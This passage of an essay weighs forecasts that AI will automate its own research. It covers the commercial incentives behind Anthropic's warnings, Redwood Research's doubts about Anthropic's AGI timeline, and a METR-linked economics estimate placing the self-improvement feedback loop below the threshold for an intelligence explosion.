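The companies also gain from such talk. If AI is about to improve itself, investors have a reason to pay for more chips now, and employees have a reason to join the company that is ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* described the June report as possible "marketing hype and bluster" and noted that faster development would require more computing power. Yet Anthropic also wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, as Scientific American reported, which fits poorly with a marketing motive. But this committed the company to little, because it expected to slow down only if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

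Gradualism had suited the companies too. Anyone who discounts it as self-interested should discount the companies' talk of acceleration equally, and look for evidence from people who don't work for them.

Some of that evidence comes from within AI safety, which is a good sign. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why its author doubted Anthropic's forecast of systems as capable as Nobel laureates by late 2026 or early 2027. Cunningham works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and his co-authors on the economics paper mostly come from universities. METR partly funded the work, and Constellation, a Berkeley centre where many AI safety groups have offices, hosted it. Cunningham and his co-authors were therefore not independent of the field, but they published a result that its more excited members would not have wanted.

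Opinion about when AI will automate AI research seems to have followed the evidence fairly well. People changed their forecasts as AI systems took on longer tasks, and could say which results had changed their minds. But people who treat an intelligence explosion as the default outcome of that automation are more confident than the evidence justifies. The best available calculation puts the feedback loop below the threshold for an explosion, and it could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, what they spend on each part of research and how much of the progress comes from AI. If those figures show the loop weakening and people still expect an explosion just as confidently, fashion will explain their confidence better than evidence does.
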